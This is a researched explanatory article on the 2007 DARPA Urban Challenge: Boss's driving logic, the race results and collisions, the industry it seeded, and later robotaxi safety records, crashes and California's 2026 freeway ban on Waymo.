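Boss's software drew a zone around each stop line, reaching 3 metres back along the lane with a metre of padding on every side. When the estimated front bumper of any vehicle, including Boss, entered a zone, the software recorded the time. It subtracted half a second from arrival times on Boss's right and added half a second to those on its left, so that near-ties went to the vehicle on the right.

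Suppose a car opposite arrives at 8.0 seconds, a car on the left at 9.8, Boss at 10.0 and a car on the right at 10.3. After the adjustment, the car on the right counts as arriving at 9.8 and the car on the left at 10.3. The order is the car opposite, the car on the right, Boss, and the car on the left. As each car leaves, its zone empties and it drops off the list. Boss goes when its own stop line is at the top and the intersection is clear.

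Boss's software kept a record for each stop line because its record of individual cars was unreliable. A tracked car could vanish for a moment and reappear as a new object. MIT's team had this problem when DARPA visited in June 2007. Its software lost track of a waiting car, gave it a new number when it reappeared and treated it as a later arrival, so MIT's vehicle went out of turn, as Fletcher and colleagues report. Boss's zones tolerated short gaps in detection, so a car that briefly disappeared kept its place in the order.

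If the car opposite had the right of way but never moved, it stayed at the top of the list and Boss kept waiting. Urmson and colleagues describe no special timer for this case, only a general check that Boss had advanced at least 10 metres towards its goal within 90 seconds. If it had not, the software declared a failure and tried something else. When Boss had the right of way but another vehicle blocked its exit from the intersection, Boss gave that vehicle 15 seconds to move. If the vehicle was still there, Boss looked for another route, and if there was none, it planned a path around the vehicle as though it had broken down.

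### Getting unstuck

After each failure, the software tried a riskier manoeuvre. On an ordinary road, it first aimed for points 20, 30 and 40 metres ahead, then for one 10 metres behind, from which it might see the obstacle at another angle. It then tried the forward points again with small changes before attempting a U-turn. It used similar sequences at intersections and in parking lots, and these could end with Boss leaving the road to get past an obstruction. If the car had moved less than a metre in five minutes, a separate program chose a random point nearby and sent Boss there.

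*Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, the team's 2009 article on Boss, calls this ability to keep going through abnormal situations and system glitches essential to the result. Boss needed it several times during the race. Coming off a dirt road, it hesitated because a badly calibrated lidar registered the slope as an obstacle. Later, a car ahead drove off, but Boss kept waiting because a bug had left the car's old position in the planner's memory. It eventually turned round and took another route, which added 2.7 kilometres.

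Luck played a part as well. Boss once swerved to avoid an oncoming robot because its software wrongly calculated that the robot was entering its lane, and DARPA happened to pause the whole course mid-swerve. When the race resumed, Boss was so close to a concrete barrier that its planner could find no safe way out. Boss turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute until its estimated position drifted by 2 centimetres, which was just enough for the planner to find a path it calculated to be safe.

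### Why Boss beat Junior

Six of the 11 vehicles finished, three of them without human intervention. DARPA ranked them after a night of reviewing violations and running times.

| Place | Team | Vehicle | Time | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tartan Racing (Carnegie Mellon) | Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe | 4 h 10 min 20 s | $2 million |
| 2 | Stanford | Junior, a Volkswagen Passat | about 4 h 29 min | $1 million |
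| 3 | VictorTango (Virginia Tech) | Odin, a hybrid Ford Escape | about 4 h 36 min | $500,000 |

The other finishers were MIT's Talos, Cornell's Skynet and the University of Pennsylvania's Ben.

Junior crossed the line first, at 1:43 p.m., with Boss a minute behind. But each vehicle was timed separately, and Boss had started late. Its time was about 19 minutes shorter than Junior's, so it must have started roughly 20 minutes later. Just before Boss's launch, the team noticed that the car was receiving no GPS signals, probably because of a giant television screen that had just been set up near the start. DARPA switched off the screen, and the team restarted the receivers.

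Boss won mainly because it drove close to the speed limits for most of the day. It averaged 14 mph, and the team estimated from simulations that the highest possible average on that course was about 16 mph. Boss made two unnecessary U-turns that added 2 miles in all, and Urmson and colleagues estimated that a human helper could have saved it about 15 minutes by stepping in on three occasions. A bug repeatedly sent Junior twice around one part of the course. Urmson and colleagues don't say how much time Junior lost this way, so the bug may account for a good share of Boss's 19-minute lead over Junior.

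Boss's reliability owed a lot to testing. It drove more than 3,000 kilometres by itself over 16 months, and the team checked new software against a playbook of more than 250 traffic situations. The team also ran endurance tests as long as the race. In one of these, they found a 2-millimetre gash in a wire that could cut all power to the vehicle, a defect they might otherwise not have discovered until Victorville.

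### Collisions and near misses

"We really had no great violations to speak of," Tether said in 2009. He added that the robots had all obeyed California's driving laws, though he acknowledged that two cars had hit each other.

In a joint paper, Fletcher and colleagues compiled a less flattering record from the webcast and the vehicles' logs, listing two collisions between robots and five close calls. About three hours into the race, MIT's Talos and Caroline, the CarOLO team's entry, collided in a parking area, and Caroline retired soon afterwards. Talos and Cornell's Skynet hit each other about 90 minutes later. DARPA called this second collision the first true accident of the day, and Urmson and colleagues also counted only one collision. The joint paper's list deserves more trust, since MIT had no reason to invent a second collision for its own vehicle.

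The accident with Skynet began at a turn lined with concrete barriers. Cornell's software had drawn the lane too narrowly there, so the barriers seemed to take up much of it. Skynet braked repeatedly. Then its sensor software falsely detected an obstacle, and Skynet backed up towards the stop line.

Talos should have queued behind Skynet's chase vehicle, but a bug had made the lane about 3 metres too wide on MIT's internal map, so Talos drove past the chase vehicle and then started to pass Skynet as well. MIT's software treated an object as moving only above 3 metres per second. Skynet was creeping forward at about half that speed, so the software treated it as a fixed obstacle and did not predict where it would go. Talos cut back to the right to enter its lane. Skynet's planner ignored Talos because it was outside the lane Cornell's software had drawn, and began to track it as a moving vehicle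 only a second before impact. Talos was moving at about 1.5 metres per second when they touched. Both vehicles had only scrapes and went on to finish.

Fletcher and colleagues argue that most of these faults were more than bugs. MIT had set its speed threshold high because parked cars and walls can seem to move when the sensor is moving, and a lower threshold would have filled the map with phantom traffic. The desert teams had faced the same choice between missing real obstacles and reacting to false ones. A simpler flaw was that Talos's emergency planning gave staying within the lane as much weight as avoiding a crash, even though the one-way road had room to spare.

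DARPA's staff prevented worse accidents. TerraMax, the Oshkosh truck that had finished last in 2005, went astray in a parking lot, and officials stopped it moments before it drove into the old commissary building. The University of Central Florida's vehicle left the road and entered a carport. In another incident, officials had paused the same vehicle in a lane that Pennsylvania's Ben was moving into, and they had to stop Ben to prevent a collision.

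Tether's claim holds only if a "great" violation means one that injured somebody or wrecked a vehicle. His statement that all the robots obeyed the law is wrong. The 11 robots had two collisions in at most about 580 miles of driving, the total if all of them had completed the 53-mile course. Fletcher and colleagues support him on one point, writing that the robots mostly drove predictably and never strained DARPA's safety measures, which they considered conservative. But those measures included a person with an E-stop behind every vehicle, and an emergency stop kept TerraMax out of the building.

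### What the course left out

The streets of Victorville had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and DARPA's traffic consisted entirely of cars. Urmson and colleagues also list dense traffic and varied weather among the difficulties real cities would add. The vehicles did not need to read stop signs, because the map gave the position of every stop line. Boss's top speed was about 30 mph.

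The human drivers were also unusual, because they were professionals who knew which cars were robots and adapted to them. DARPA told the teams afterwards that some drivers, unnerved because they could not make eye contact, had watched the robots' front wheels to guess where the cars would go next. Boss could not interpret a wave or a glance. Its developers suggested that people might get used to the way robots drive, but they knew of no method to verify that such a car would behave safely in traffic, and they expected that their own playbook of test situations would not be enough for a car on the market.

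## What did the contests lead to in industry, in the armed forces and in the debate over safety?

In February 2009, Tether told DARPA's interviewer that the contests had produced "lots of payoffs". His examples included General Motors, where money troubles had since slowed the work, and Caterpillar, which was making driverless tractors. He could not have known about the most important payoff, a secret self-driving car project that Google was just starting. The project later became the company Waymo, which had 4,488 driverless vehicles by November 2026, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

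### From contest teams to companies

Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, also led Google's project. When he announced it in October 2010, he named three colleagues from the contests. Chris Urmson had been technical lead on Boss, Michael Montemerlo had led the work on Stanley's software, and Anthony Levandowski had entered a driverless motorcycle in the desert races. Dmitri Dolgov, who had worked on Stanford's Junior, joined too and became Waymo's co-chief executive in 2021. Google's team therefore included members of the teams that won in 2005 and 2007. By the time of the announcement, its cars had driven more than 140,000 miles, a figure that Berger and Rumpe (2014), in *Autonomous Driving-5 Years after the Urban Challenge*, took from Thrun.

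Many founders of the companies that followed co-wrote one of two papers from 2008. Urmson, Drew Bagnell, Bryan Salesky and Dave Ferguson co-wrote the paper on Boss, and Jesse Levinson co-wrote Stanford's paper on Junior.

| Company | Contest veterans among its founders | Contest vehicle | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise (2013) | Kyle Vogt | An MIT student entry for the desert race | General Motors bought it in 2016 and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
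| Zoox (2014) | Jesse Levinson | Junior | Amazon bought it in 2020; it opened robotaxi rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 |
| Argo AI (2016) | Bryan Salesky | Boss | It closed in October 2022, after Ford and Volkswagen withdrew |
| Nuro (2016) | Dave Ferguson | Boss | It agreed in July 2025 to supply the driving system for Uber robotaxis built by Lucid |
| Aurora (2017) | Chris Urmson, Drew Bagnell | Boss | It began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025 |

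The founders' histories link Cruise and Zoox to MIT and Stanford, although *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025) credits Carnegie Mellon alumni with helping to start both companies. Carnegie Mellon's people went to Aurora, Argo AI and Nuro, and to Uber, which hired dozens of the university's robotics staff in 2015. Levandowski joined Uber in 2016, when it bought the truck company he had founded after leaving Google. Waymo sued Uber over files he had taken from Google, and he later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

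### A lidar built for the desert

Team DAD, which had nearly matched Carnegie Mellon in 2004, was two brothers, David and Bruce Hall. Their truck used cameras that year. David Hall ran Velodyne, a loudspeaker maker, and for the 2005 race he built a spinning lidar with 64 lasers. The truck did not finish, but Velodyne began to sell the sensor.

Stanley's laser scanners pointed only forward, which was enough on an empty desert road. A car in traffic also needs to detect vehicles beside and behind it, and Hall's Velodyne sensor covered the full circle. Boss carried one in 2007, as did most of the other finishers. Berger and Rumpe report that Stanford researchers also used a Velodyne to record street scenes and published nearly 14,000 labelled tracks of moving objects, which other groups could use to develop software that distinguishes pedestrians and cyclists from cars.

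According to Buntz, the 64-laser model cost $75,000 in 2007, while today's automotive lidars cost in the low hundreds of dollars. Velodyne lost its lead as prices fell. Waymo designed its own lidars, and Velodyne merged with a rival, Ouster, in 2023.

### Did the contests launch the industry?

Thrun later called Stanley's win "truly the birth moment of the modern self-driving car", but he had led the team that built Stanley. DARPA (2014) was more careful on the tenth anniversary of the first race, conceding that the effects of the contests were not easy to quantify.

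Research on driverless cars began before the contests. Carnegie Mellon and Dickmanns's group in Munich had cars steering themselves on highways in 1995, and Hu (2022), in *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, cites work from 1988 on driving with a neural network. Most of the money for developing them came from sources other than DARPA. DARPA's prizes and grants for the three contests totaled at most $16.5 million, while General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise alone.

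The contest vehicles also lacked much of the technology that a robotaxi needs. Berger and Rumpe searched what the Urban Challenge finalists had published in the five years after the race for work on problems DARPA had left out. They found methods for detecting traffic lights, including one by Urmson and a colleague, but lens flare and heavy rain still caused trouble. Camera-based methods for detecting cyclists depended on outside light and were not reliable enough to use on their own. Much of the later progress came from deep neural networks trained on large collections of labelled images, which Hu credits with advancing computer vision over the following decade. One of his two main examples is AlexNet, a 2012 network for classifying photographs.

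Driverless mine trucks would probably have arrived without the contests, judging by a rough comparison of two manufacturers. Driverless trucks from Caterpillar, one of Boss's backers, have moved about 9.3 billion tonnes, by Buntz's figures, while those from Komatsu, which had no part in Boss, have moved over 10 billion.

The case that the contests launched robotaxis is stronger, because Google built its project around people whom the contests had brought into the field or tested in public. Without the contests, some company would probably still have tried to build robotaxis once computer vision had improved, but it would likely have started later and with fewer engineers who had already put a whole vehicle on the road. It is fair to say that the contests launched the first companies and the careers of their staff, but saying that they launched the cars now carrying passengers gives them too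 much credit. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix only in 2020, thirteen years after Boss won the 2007 contest.

### What the armed forces got

The Army missed the goal of making one-third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Congress had counted only vehicles acquired through the Future Combat System, and the Pentagon cancelled that programme's vehicles in 2009, so the fleet never existed. The Army had no other driverless combat vehicles in regular service. In its 2014 review, DARPA gave two examples of military work on autonomous ground vehicles. Oshkosh had developed a version of TerraMax for the Marine Corps, and Torc Robotics, a partner in Virginia Tech's 2007 entry, was still developing driving systems for Marine vehicles.

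Tether's own forecast was also much too optimistic. In the 2009 interview he said that the services would have convoys "not being driven by people" in 5 to 10 years, or between 2014 and 2019. When that period ended, the Army was still testing trucks that followed a lead vehicle driven by a soldier. Such a system takes some soldiers out of the convoy, which was part of Tether's purpose.

A military truck cannot count on the detailed maps that robotaxis use, and an enemy may jam GPS. DARPA's current programme, Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), therefore develops software that can drive different types of vehicle at speed across country without roads, maps or GPS, according to DARPA's *Racing at the edge* (2025). DARPA reported that in trials in Texas in late 2023, vehicles with nobody aboard drove more than 150 miles off road at up to 30 mph. Stanley had averaged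 19 mph along a marked route. Research teams have formed companies to sell the results, but in May 2025 the programme's manager was still discussing unusual situations that the software had yet to master. The Army halted its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme that year without having fielded a vehicle.

Unmanned vehicles have transformed warfare in the air instead. Buntz notes that Russia and Ukraine have flown thousands of drones a day.

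### Why finishing a course proves little

Some simple arithmetic shows why winning a race could not prove that Boss would be safe in ordinary traffic. If crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

*P* = *e*^(−*rn*)

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, it would still have about an 85 percent chance of completing the 53-mile Urban Challenge without a crash. The robots of 2007 may not have been much better. They had two collisions, or at least one every 290 miles, though two events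 are too few for a reliable rate.

The same formula gives the distance needed to show that a car is safe. Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, a car must drive 3/*r* miles without a crash before one can be 95 percent confident that its crash rate per mile is below *r*. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, by the company's estimate, so showing that a car does better takes about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. For crashes with serious injuries, at 0.21 per million miles, it takes 14 million miles. For deaths, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that it would take 275 million miles.

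A company that wants to show its cars are safe has to count crashes over many miles and compare the rate with that of human drivers, and no contest could be long enough for that. Simulation can help to find faults earlier. Berger and Rumpe, who had organised the team behind Caroline, argued that test drives like those of 2007 were not enough for a car on the market. They wrote that, with a tight schedule and a limited environment, every team had concentrated on how its car would perform in the qualification event and the final. That was sensible preparation for a race, but it left much of the engineering for ordinary traffic undone.

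### Tempe and San Francisco

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres ahead. At 44 mph, hard braking on a dry road would have stopped the car in about 30 metres. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. MIT's software had made a similar mistake with a waiting car in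 2007.

When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did nothing for a second. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, which had also been a problem for the desert vehicles. Uber was relying on the operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and held that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, supervised its operators badly and disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The board did not trace any of this to the contests, even though Uber had hired many of their veterans.

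On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the end of the video, and that staff who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors gave up on its robotaxis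 a month later.

### How good is Waymo's record?

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. They had 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

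Company employees co-wrote much of the research behind such figures, as Gizmodo pointed out, although the papers were peer-reviewed and the crash data are public. Independent researchers have now reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles with 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90 percent fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance.

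The percentage depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's own injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but its benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises it because people fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable but can only be approximate. The choice of method can greatly affect the result. In San Francisco, Waymo calculates 90 percent fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes, a broader category that includes minor ones.

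Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt, while about half of the driverless cars that crash are unoccupied. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of several companies' driverless cars with crashes of human-driven cars and estimated that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes overall, and in 44 percent of those in which the car had people in it.

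If these doubts are right, Waymo's advantage is smaller but does not disappear. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the benchmark falls to 2.56 and the reduction to 74 percent. If Waymo's rate is instead raised in proportion to Jang's figures, as though every car had been occupied, it becomes about 1.04 and the reduction is 72 percent. With both changes, the reduction is still 59 percent. This check is crude because Jang's data cover an earlier period and other companies, but the error would have to be much larger for Waymo's cars to be as dangerous as human drivers on city streets.

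Jang also found that the driverless cars rarely hit the car ahead in rear-end collisions. In the more severe ones, they did so about once for every eight times that another car hit them from behind. Waymo's data fit this pattern. Its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48 percent fewer injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another.

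The evidence is thinner for the worst crashes and for other companies. A group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York's existing for-hire vehicles, but the newsletter writer Andrew Miller says this is wrong. Waymo's own count includes only about three serious crashes, so small differences in what one includes can change the rate a great deal. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says this leaves safety claims without a common yardstick.

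### California's freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5. In a separate incident, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

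Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to pause its freeway rides and recall thousands of cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo gradually resumed the rides from late July. Its recall documents list eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. After the ban, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, out of the 13 where it operates (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

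Waymo's crash statistics cannot show whether the DMV was right, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not count as crashes. But a car that enters a closed lane can kill a road worker, and the same fault had recurred after Waymo tried to fix it. The ban is consistent with a good record on city streets, where Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week.

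Waymo filed two recalls within days of the ban, each covering its whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo's remedy for the freeway fault so far is to keep the cars off freeways. Federal regulators are also investigating whether a 2025 recall kept the cars from driving past stopped school buses (Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

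Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo changes its software so often that its past miles may be a poor guide to the cars now on the road. He also objected to calling the cars autonomous, since remote staff step in when they get into difficulty. He said robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to become widespread. Before California lifts its ban, Waymo must show that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles on freeways and respond to them safely.
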